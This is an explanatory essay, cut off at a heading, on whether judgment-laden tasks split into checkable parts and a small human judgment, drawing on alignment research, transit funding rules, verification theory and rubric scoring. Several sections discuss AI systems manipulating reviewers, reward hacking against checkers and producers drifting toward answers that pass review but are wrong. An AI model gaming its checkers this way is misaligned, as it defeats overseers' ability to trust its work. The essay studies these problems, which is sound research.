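# Whether judgment-laden tasks split into checkable parts and a small human residue

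## What does it mean to split a judgment-laden task into checkable parts and a human residue?

For some tasks, no one can write down a complete test of success. Examples include explaining a subject to a newcomer, designing a transport system, and deciding what to research next. Such tasks pose a problem for AI safety, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because people who rely on a system's work need to tell good work from work that only looks good. One proposed solution is to divide the task so that machines do most of the pieces, mechanical tests check those pieces, and people judge only a small remainder.

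*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a case in which someone has built an artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and wants it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The builders think the system is safe but are not certain, so they run it in isolation, first on data for an invented city and then on data for stranger ones. The designs seem reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Should the builders now give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes?

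Some parts of judging a transit plan are easy to check. A program can check whether the timetable requires a bus to be in two places at once. Engineers can check whether a viaduct's design can bear its load, and anyone with a spreadsheet can redo the cost arithmetic. But no procedure settles whose journeys matter most, or whether the city that grows up around the lines will be a good one.

A *judgment-laden task* is one whose success nobody can fully state or test without a person judging the result. Transit design as a whole is an example. The timetable is a *checkable part* of it, meaning a subtask whose output a fixed procedure can test without new human judgment, although somebody used judgment to write the procedure. The *verifier* is whatever does the testing, which can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a measurement, or a model or person applying stated criteria.

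*Decomposition* means dividing a task into subtasks that different workers can do or check separately, and *recombination* means combining the results into one output or verdict. The *human residue* is the judgment that people must still supply after the checkable parts are dealt with. The *interface* consists of the points where that judgment enters the task and the forms it takes, such as a goal, a score or a choice between two maps. An interface is thin if little information crosses it.

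### How one agency turns a value judgment into a number

Governments already split transit decisions in roughly this way, with no AI involved. The US Federal Transit Administration's *Capital Investment Grants Final Policy Guidance* (2025) sets out how the agency rates requests for money to build new rail and bus lines. For large projects, one criterion is cost per trip:

cost per trip = (annualized construction cost + annual running cost) ÷ forecast trips per year

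A project earns the top rating on this criterion if the result is under $8. Another criterion, mobility, is based on the number of trips, but the agency counts each trip by a "transit dependent" person five times, instead of once as in the cost formula. Depending on the forecasting model, a "transit dependent" person is someone from a household without a car or someone in the lowest local income bracket.

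Two hypothetical lines, north and south, show how much depends on the five. Each costs $90 million a year, but only the north line runs through suburbs where every household has a car.

| | North line | South line |
|---|---|---|
| Trips a year by transit-dependent people | 0 | 2 million |
| Trips a year by everyone else | 10 million | 4 million |
| Cost per trip | $9.00 | $15.00 |
| Mobility score if the weight is 2 | 10 million | 8 million |
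| Mobility score if the weight is 5 | 10 million | 14 million |

The north line wins on cost. On mobility, the winner depends on the weight, and the order flips at exactly three. According to HDR's *Federal transit policy update summary* (2025), an engineering firm's digest of the rules, the agency raised the weight from two to five in its December 2024 guidance. The arithmetic is as easy to check at five as at two. The judgment about whose journeys matter enters the calculation only as this one number, which officials picked. The agency kept the five in its November 2025 guidance, but the number may not last. NACTO's *Proposed changes to federal transit program will make it harder* (2026), a letter from an association of city transport officials, objects to a further round of proposed revisions.

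Some parts of the scheme are harder to check than the arithmetic. The trips in the formula are forecasts, so a checker can confirm that the division is right without learning whether the riders will appear. For economic development, officials read local plans and decide, for example, whether zoning "strongly" or only "moderately" supports transit. They are applying stated criteria, so they are verifiers in a sense, but choosing between "strongly" and "moderately" takes a good deal of judgment.

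People also have to choose what the tests measure. The Federal Transit Administration's *Notice of Availability of Final Policy Guidance for the Capital Investment Grants* (2025) explains why the agency stopped using the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions, to score environmental benefits. The agency called the calculation complex and some of its assumed values arbitrary, and it cited an executive order that had withdrawn the government's estimates. Under the new rule, a project rates High if any of it lies in an area that fails, or used to fail, federal air quality standards, and Medium if none of it does. Anyone can check the rating by looking up the area. But two projects in the same area now get the same rating regardless of how many car journeys each replaces. About half of the 16 respondents to the proposal opposed the change, and one complained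 that it left the agency no real analysis to do. Better checking could not have resolved that dispute, because it was about what should count as a benefit.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and shared mistakes

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sort tasks along a spectrum that they credit to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. *Fuzzy tasks* lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

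*Benchmarking real work* (2026), a post about testing AI systems, distinguishes two reasons a task can be fuzzy. The goal may be unclear, or the goal may be clear but success hard to check. "A good city" is an unclear goal. "Less traffic on the ring road in twenty years" is clear enough, but nobody can check it when the council votes. A person can fix an unclear goal by making a choice, as the transit officials did with their five, but a choice can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. The post also warns that fuzzy tasks seldom get into benchmarks because they are hard to grade, so benchmark scores may overstate how well AI systems handle long, open-ended work.

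A fuzzy task can be easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether a photograph contains a bus, which almost anyone can do, though few people could write down a rule for it. They worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgment is systematically wrong as well as vague. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence. Polling more of them would not have helped, because voting tends to cancel independent errors and these physicists shared the same one. Correcting that error took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

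How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is judging, since a specialist may see at once what a layperson cannot. So we need to know how hard the human residue is to judge, as well as how large it is. A large residue of bus questions would take time but do little harm, whereas a single aether question could make the project fail, even though the people answering it would feel quite sure of their answer.

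### Where the hope comes from, and what it assumes

Kumar and Garrabrant came to the idea from a concern about *human models*, meaning information inside an AI system about what people want, approve of or do. A system without such information would be worse at manipulating people. Its transit design looking good would also be better evidence that the design was good, because the system could not have used knowledge of reviewers' tastes to win their approval.

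To get useful work from a system like that, someone has to turn useful tasks into what Kumar and Garrabrant call "well-specified, human-independent tasks", and they doubt that this is easy. Explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. For example, a transit system is for people to use, so it seems difficult even to state the problem without some model of them. Someone also has to put the solutions to use. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even with a machine that had mastered theorem proving, or manufacturing with atomic precision, it would still not be obvious how to get to a better future.

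Leike wants the split for speed. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, the plan is to hand research tasks to AI systems one type at a time while people concentrate on whatever remains. This version of the split allows human models and requires only that the work left to people shrink.

The two motives differ, but the hope behind both rests on the same five premises:

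1. The task divides into checkable parts and a residue.
2. Checking a part costs less than making it.
3. Sound parts give a sound whole.
4. The residue is small.
5. People can supply the residue well through a thin interface.

Any one of these claims can fail while the rest hold. The claim that the task divides, for example, is disputed. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written at Anthropic, raises the possibility that the harder "taste" parts of research might resist automation while machines take over the engineering around them. A commenter on the post argues that judgment is needed throughout the work, since a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of small decisions about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to flag. A defender of the split can answer that most of these decisions hardly matter. That may well be true, but someone would have to know which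 ones do. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some subtasks to stay fuzzy after any split, but they think splitting still helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole task.

*Benchmarking real work* guesses that engineers who have just finished a piece of work could probably judge an AI system's attempt at it in under 5 percent of the time the work took. Checking would be this quick only because the engineers had already done the work themselves.

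Parts that are each correct can also fail to fit together. A city's timetable may be feasible with forty trains, and its budget may add up correctly with thirty. Each passes its own test, but the city cannot run the service because it has budgeted for too few trains.

### Three measures of "small"

The premise that the residue is small is usually too vague, because "small" can refer to a share of hours, decisions or value.

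Houston's redesign of its bus network illustrates the first. According to Smart Growth America's *Houston, we have a solution*, a stakeholder group met five times and advised on the balance between ridership and coverage. A transit agency that wants ridership runs frequent buses where many people live and work, while one that wants coverage spreads its buses thinly so that nearly everyone has some service. To prepare the group, the consultant Jarrett Walker had its members play a planning game. Each team got a map of the service area divided into squares, showing the residents and jobs in each, and a fixed number of points that represented the budget. Frequent routes used more points. The stakeholders therefore received a great deal of information and gave back mainly a view on one trade-off.

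Five meetings are a tiny share of the hours that go into redesigning a city's buses, but much depended on them, because a group that strongly favoured coverage would have steered the planners to a different network. A case study on the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, gives the forecasts made at the time: 117 percent more people living within half a mile of frequent service, and ridership up by 20 percent within a few years. Those forecasts are for the whole redesign, so nobody can credit them to the meetings alone.

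The human share of a task can also be measured by counting decisions, but this measure is unstable. A big bus network has thousands of stops, and each placement trades a shorter walk for some riders against a slower ride for everyone already on board. The human share of decisions is enormous if people place every stop, but close to zero if they set one exchange rate between walking time and riding time and let a program apply it, even though the stops might end up in the same places.

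Value is harder to define. One workable measure of the human share is how much worse the result would be if people made their decisions badly and everything else was done well. In the two-line example, choosing the weight takes almost no time and is one decision among thousands, but it may determine which neighbourhood gets a railway. Shares of value measured this way need not add up to 100 percent. A viaduct collapse would also destroy most of a line's value, so the structural calculation and the choice of route can each account for nearly all of it. A claim that "90 percent of the value is checkable" has no clear meaning unless the parts contribute separately.

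Leike has used two different measures for how much research could be automated. In the 2023 interview, Leike counts tasks and says that automating 99 or 99.9 percent of them would multiply research output a hundredfold or a thousandfold. That follows if the tasks take about equal time. If the last 1 percent of tasks used to fill 10 percent of the hours, output could rise at most tenfold. In the 2026 post, Leike counts hours and says that taste-based decisions take up "only a very small fraction of the time" that alignment research now requires. Leike uses this to argue that researchers would get far more done even if nobody ever automated taste. Hours are the right measure for that argument, but they don't measure how much of the research's value depends on taste. Leike also concedes in the 2026 post that the team he leads made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, after spending a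 good part of the year on them.

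## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Dividing a task saves people work only if checking the pieces takes less effort than producing them. People who argue that this holds in research or engineering often start from computer science, which has an exact version of the claim.

### P, NP and certificates

Suppose a bus must leave its depot, visit 20 stops and return, by a route no longer than 60 kilometres. Finding such a route can be hard, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which to visit 20 stops. Checking a proposed route is easy, because a program only has to confirm that every stop appears and add up 21 distances. The route is a *certificate*, evidence that lets someone confirm a yes answer without repeating the search.

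*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *P* is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time with no certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The *P versus NP* question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ. If so, then for some questions, including the bus route, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but cannot always find one quickly.

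The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is yes, so there may be no short way to prove that no route under 60 kilometres exists. Similarly, you can prove that a program has a bug with one input that crashes it, but you can't prove that it has no bugs that way.

### The case that checking is easier

Leike thinks the pattern holds far beyond formal problems. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a language model that writes a whole codebase. People are bad at finding bugs in code, so a person reading the codebase would miss many. But if a second model names a line, gives an input and explains what goes wrong, the person only has to look at that line and check whether the claim is true.

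Some evidence suggests that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) reports that people found 50 percent more flaws in work when a model wrote critiques for them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software and that outside firms have helped to validate. By 2 November the company had reported 5,087 of these flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that had been patched. People can evidently confirm thousands of bugs once a model has pointed them out, although far fewer are known to have been fixed.

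Leike's essay also gives everyday examples. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers spend much less time judging work than their staff spend doing it, and if those judgments carried no information, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

The example closest to research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours reviewing it. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same accept-or-reject decision 77 percent of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the reviews contain real information, but less than a reader might infer from the 77 percent alone.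 Committees can also agree because they share a mistake, as the physicists did over the aether. Leike claims only that reviewers can judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS, a standard that NeurIPS reviewers themselves set.

Leike also argues that if the principle were false, someone who solved a problem in AI alignment could not convince anyone else, because other people would find the solution as hard to evaluate as to invent. Every AI developer would have to discover it separately. This is a fair point about research by people, but it may not apply to research by machines, since a proposal from a person trying to solve a problem could be easier to judge than one from a system that has learned to score well.

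The essay also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognising that a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Leike also worries about code that reviewers dare not run because it might contain an attack. Rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

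Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the premise a bigger role. Wei, an AI researcher, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A verifier can therefore supply the training signal. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

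1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. The verifier can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The verifier can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five. Planning a city's bus network has few of them, because planners disagree about what makes a plan good and ridership takes years to develop.

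Wei thinks some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a maths competition, and with good test cases, a machine can mark a programming exercise. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, so this saves the most work when they can be reused for many attempts.

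One of Wei's examples is weaker than it looks. Wei says that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but can't tell from visiting the site whether it stores passwords safely.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. NP contains only questions whose yes answers are easy to check. So if P and NP differ, that shows only that checking can be easier than producing *among problems that are easy to check*, which is much less impressive. It does not tell us how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check. Wentworth suspects that everyday experience is biased in the same way, because people tend to outsource the jobs whose results they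 can judge.

Wentworth then gives a problem where checking an answer is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running for ever, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Even short programs can be hard to check. For example, a few lines of code can search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop on finding one. Fermat wrote down the claim in about 1637, but nobody knew that this program would never halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995.

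The objection matters more for ordinary purchases. Someone who wants the refrigerator that best fits their long-term values can check the price and measure the door, but cannot write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. A mathematical proof that one model is best would not help, because it would have to assume something about the buyer's values, and few people know their own values well enough to spot a wrong assumption. Similarly, a chair can feel fine in the shop but give its owner a sore neck after a month of desk work, and even then the owner may not realise that the chair is to blame.

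A company that pays a contractor to write part of an app wants to know that the code does what it should and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving such things, but Wentworth thinks that expressing what the company wants in a tool's language could be as much work as writing the code. Seeing the result does not always help either. If 100 people each build one part of a product and the product fails, the person who made one of the connectors may never find out whether it was at fault.

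One commenter on Wentworth's argument noticed that answers to "Does this program halt?" and "Which refrigerator is best for me?" are hard to check for different reasons. The halting question is precise, but no procedure can answer it for every program. The refrigerator question is hard because it is not yet precise. If the buyer could write a formula that scored refrigerators, a computer could score every one in the shop and pick the winner, and both producing and checking the answer would be easy. The buyer lacks that formula, and more computing power would not provide it. The difficulty is again an unclear goal, which someone has to settle by making a choice, so P versus NP has no bearing on it.

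### Sending the work back

The main reply to Wentworth is that a checker does not have to handle every case. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for more sand. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can refuse any program that might not. A cooperative producer can easily write one that obviously halts.

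The customer can also ask for a certificate. Deciding whether a huge number is the product of exactly two primes can be very slow, but multiplying two large primes is quick. If the producer supplies 89 and 97 along with 8,633, the check is trivial. Proofs work the same way. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a version by Claude that a computer can check.

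The formal argument at the core of this reply is sound. For any one yes-or-no question, checking the answer need never be harder than finding it, because a checker can always find the answer independently and compare. Wentworth's example doesn't contradict this, because it changes the question. The producer picks one convenient program, while the checker has to handle whatever program arrives.

Wentworth replies that the checker may really be in that position. Sending back unclear work does not catch work that looks fine but is wrong. A producer under pressure to pass will tend towards such work, because those are the wrong answers that get through. A contractor who learns from experience which code passes review may, without any malice, drift towards code that reviewers like and away from code that works.

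The defenders answer that somebody else can point out the trick. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, and one defender who looked at some results found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth replied that nobody would know of an attack too subtle to recognise even after an explanation, so the lack of known examples proves little. The defender reasonably answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, ten hours or a hundred. And in software, a person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. That works less well for a transit plan, because nobody can make the plan fail in advance.

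Another commenter noted that if an AI system keeps pointing out bugs and people keep fixing them, the code improves, but no one ever learns that the last bug is gone. Neither side really resolved this problem.

How reliable a check must be depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Wentworth says that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss some errors, and that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The defender replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a decent chance of catching each problem is enough to make delegation useful. Both seem right about the cases they have in mind. A decent chance is fine for a conference paper but would be alarming for software that controls railway signals.

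### A good checker can pass mostly wrong answers

How far a checker's approval can be trusted also depends on what share of the candidates are wrong. Suppose 1 percent of the candidate answers to a problem are right, and a checker passes 99 percent of the right ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and 99 of those pass, while 9,900 are wrong and 198 of those pass. Only a third of the 297 candidates that pass are right.

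In general, if a share *r* of candidates is right, and the checker passes a share *t* of right ones and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

share of passed candidates that are right = *rt* ÷ (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Small changes to the starting numbers have large effects:

| Situation | Right candidates passed, per 10,000 | Wrong candidates passed, per 10,000 | Share of passed that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
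| Starting case | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| Harder problem: only 0.1% of candidates are right | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Producer finds the checker's weak spots: 20% of wrong candidates pass | 99 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Second checker with the same error rates and independent errors | 98 | 4 | 96% |

Drawing more candidates at random does no harm by itself, because the share stays at a third whether there are a thousand candidates or a million. But people usually search harder because the problem is harder, and then right answers are rarer, as in the second row. In the extreme case, the producer cannot find a right answer at all. A person might then give up and say so, but a program that keeps trying until something passes has an 87 percent chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 100 tries, if the checker's errors are independent from one try to the next.

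Training against the checker is more dangerous because it changes which wrong answers the checker sees. Each time a wrong answer passes, training makes similar answers more likely, and after enough rounds the 2 percent figure no longer applies. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in ways that don't serve the purpose it stands for. Something similar happens when the checker gives marks and the user keeps only the top-scoring candidate out of thousands. A candidate can come top because it is very good or because the checker happened to overrate it. When very good candidates are scarce, the top one is usually overrated.

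The last row of the table is the hopeful one, because there a second check turns a poor filter into a good one. That gain depends on the two checkers making different mistakes, since a second checker that misses the same errors as the first adds almost nothing.

### Strong producers make mistakes that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well language models check answers. They used each of 15 models, 14 open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both to produce solutions and to check them. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Every question had a known right answer, which the verifiers did not see. Each producer tried each problem 64 times. The verifiers read samples of eight attempts, half right and half wrong where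 possible, and wrote out some reasoning about each attempt before judging it "correct" or "incorrect".

Most verifiers were good at accepting right answers, especially on easy problems, but how often they caught wrong ones depended heavily on which model had produced them. For a fair comparison, the study used only problems that every producing model had got wrong at least once. On maths, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The examples examined suggest that weak models' mistakes are easier to spot because their solutions often contradict themselves. A strong model may overlook one case near the start and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong.

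Checking helps less with the strong model, but its users are not necessarily worse off, because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers from both models, and the weak model is right 50 percent of the time and the strong model 80 percent. Filtering then raises the share of right answers to 74 percent for the weak model but only to 81 percent for the strong one. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own filtering tests, where weak and middling producers gained the most.

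Models that were better at solving problems tended to be better at checking them, but on hard maths problems the verifiers' accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This seems to be partly because the verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, they may then reject a right answer because their own is wrong. Their checking is partly a second attempt at producing an answer, which removes much of the advantage that checking should have.

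These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer verifiers would probably do better. But newer producers make fewer and subtler mistakes, so it is hard to say whether the gap has widened or narrowed. In the study, every question had a definite right answer and no producer had been trained to fool the verifier. Verifiers would lack both advantages on judgment-laden tasks.

### Proofs and preprints

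None of this applies to a verifier that never passes a wrong answer, and proof checkers come close to that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs have historically taken years of expert effort. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

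A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs for 239 such tests. They establish that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes, not just those someone has tried.

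Smith (2026) gives the proofs' length in the title of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody needs to read the proofs, whichever count is right. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. The table's 2 percent therefore falls very close to zero, and the producer can search without limit.

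People still have to check the statement that the proof proves. Keles, a software engineer who is enthusiastic about formal verification, points out that the proofs rest on definitions and on a model of how the machine behaves, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux. A mistake in either could undermine the result. Keles would like people to name the property they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". The property here is that the program does not crash, which would also be true of an image library that returned a blank picture for every file.

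Keles says that choosing the right property to prove used to get a lot of attention because such proofs were rare, researchers staked their reputations on them, and other experts reviewed them at length. AI systems now produce far more of these proofs than those experts can review.

Scientific papers have reached that point already. Researchers use arXiv, a free online server, to share papers before or without formal peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began to limit how much each person may submit. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap and explains that, before AI, the time it took to write a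 paper had kept submissions down.

Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, says it allows two submissions a month and three active at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi accepts that the moderators face a huge load, but objects that human capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month.

Screening became the bottleneck even though it is much less work than reviewing a paper properly. This can happen without papers becoming harder to check, as Leike's figures for NeurIPS help to show. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, reviewers can get through about 83 papers in the time it takes to write one. If AI tools cut the writing to 10 hours, the review takes longer than the writing, even though reviewers work as fast as before. Checking was quick compared with human writing, and that advantage shrinks as writing gets faster, unless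 machines take over the checking as well.

### When checking is cheaper

Checking should stay easier than producing when a task meets three conditions. One is a fixed specification. Someone has to decide what counts as success before the work arrives, so that the verifier only has to apply that decision. A request for a bus route of at most 60 kilometres has a fixed specification, unlike a request for the best refrigerator. Writing the specification also takes work, which should be counted in the total effort.

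The task also needs a certificate short enough for whoever has to read it. A computer can check 180 million lines of proof, but a reviewer with three hours would struggle with Wiles's 129 pages. Certificates are hardest to get for claims that something, such as a security hole, is absent, so it is important that machines can now write some of these.

Finally, the test must not leave out any important property, which is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a program finds a bus route of 59 kilometres that passes the test but goes down a street too narrow for buses. A human planner would have avoided the street without being told, but a program that searches for short routes will take it whenever doing so saves distance. The city can add street widths to the test once somebody has thought of them, but the next route may pass a school gate just as the children come out. The test cannot show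 whether its list of properties is complete, so a person has to judge that.

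## When do good parts add up to a good whole?

A mathematical proof is sound if all its parts are sound. If the axioms are true and every step follows from earlier lines, the conclusion is true, however long the proof is. A proof checker can check the lines one at a time without assessing the whole. This works because the proof records which earlier lines each step relies on, so checking a step includes checking that it fits with them.

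Most work has no such record. Even so, one extra check would have caught the earlier mismatch between a timetable for forty trains and a budget for thirty. It is harder to know what to do when the parts fit together but the value of the whole doesn't follow from the values of the parts.

### When value is a sum

The simplest way to value a whole is to score each part and add up the scores:

V = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

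Here each *x* is the level of one attribute, such as journey time or cost. Each *v* turns that level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights λ add up to 1. A formula like this suits divided work, because one person can score the journey times and another the stations without either needing to know what the other found.

In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), the economist Gerard Debreu worked out when a person's preferences fit such a sum. A 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the result a standard tool for analysing decisions. If at least three attributes matter to the person and the preferences meet some technical conditions, such as having no sudden jumps, a weighted sum exists if and only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that, for any group of attributes, the person ranks the combinations within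 the group the same way whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes.

A bus stop and a bus route fail the test. Suppose a village values them as follows, in thousands of dollars a year:

| | No route | Route |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | 10 |

A bus stop without buses is worth a little to a village because people can shelter there from the rain, but a bus that drives through without stopping is worth nothing. If the stop costs $3,000 a year, the village would pay for it if it had the bus route and would otherwise keep the money. Its choice between the stop and $3,000 therefore depends on a third attribute, the route.

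No weighted sum can match those preferences. Each comparison has the route on both sides or on neither, so the route's score cancels out. The sum would then have to rank the stop above the money in both comparisons or below it in both.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point about value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples was a person admiring something beautiful. He thought a beautiful object has almost no value if nobody is aware of it, and bare awareness has little value either, but the two together are very valuable. Debreu's theorem is about what a person prefers and Moore's claim is about what is good, so neither proves the other. Both imply that scoring each part separately can leave out most of what matters.

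Sometimes the repair is easy. The village can replace "stop" and "route" with a single attribute, "a bus that people can board", and weigh that against the cost. But someone has to notice that the stop and the route have to be judged together.

Even when a correct sum exists, people can easily write down the wrong one. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a model with 134 attributes, built to compare 43 ideas for US Air Force systems. Analysts usually build such models by asking about one attribute at a time, for example which level would be halfway between the worst and the best. Smith and Dyer explain that this shortcut also requires *difference independence*, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same amount whatever the levels of the others.

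Their example is a person who values a period of life at the product of its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for spending. A sum can represent these preferences, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But better health is worth more to someone who has longer to enjoy it, so difference independence fails.

The mistake can reverse a ranking. Suppose quality ranges from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years. One option is two years in perfect health, and the other is 18 years at a quality of 0.5, with the same spending in both. The person's real values are 1 × √2 ≈ 1.4 and 0.5 × √18 ≈ 2.1, so the longer life is better. An analyst who scores quality and length separately and weights them equally gets 0.60 for the short life and 0.49 for the long one. Other weights would rank this pair correctly but get other pairs wrong.

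Smith and Dyer recommend checking two things before adding anything up: whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others, and whether the value of improving one attribute depends on the levels of the others.

### A rubric score is a weighted sum

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one at a time. AI developers use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no exact test, such as giving medical advice. For each answer, a judge, usually another AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program works out

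score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. The model then learns by reinforcement learning, with this score in place of a test result.

With a rubric, anyone can read the criteria and see which ones an answer failed, which is impossible if a judge only gives a mark out of ten. But the score is a sum, so it is accurate only if the value of meeting one criterion doesn't depend on which others the answer meets.

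Suppose a parent describes a sick baby, and a rubric grades replies on ten equally weighted criteria. One is the key medical decision, that the baby needs emergency care now. The other nine are minor points, such as offering fluids or explaining how to use a thermometer. Answer A gives the decision and three minor points. Answer B gives all nine minor points but leaves out the decision.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
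|---|---|---|
| Ten equal criteria | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Decision counts three times as much | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Decision and A's three minor points count only together (weight 4), other six only together (weight 6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All ten count only together | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum puts B, the dangerous answer, far ahead, and tripling the weight of the decision doesn't change the order. The other answer would win only if the decision had more than six times the weight of a minor point, and a longer list of minor points would raise that threshold. Grouping the criteria shrinks B's lead from 0.5 to 0.2, because B's three points in the first group no longer count without the decision. B still wins because the scores for the two groups are added together, so six minor points can make up for missing the emergency. Requiring all ten criteria together removes that problem, but the two answers then get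 the same score, so a model in training learns nothing from the difference between them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on medical rubrics, uses a short calculation to show that grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the score. Suppose a model makes each minor point 90 percent of the time but gets the decision right only 10 percent of the time. Under the plain sum, raising either probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score. The minor point is probably much easier to learn, so the plain sum does little to steer training toward the decision.

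In the first group, meeting a criterion adds to the score only if the answer also meets the other three. If the criteria are independent, ten more points on the decision add 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.029 to the score. This is now nine times as much as ten more points on a minor criterion, which add 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.003.

### What models learn from rubric scores

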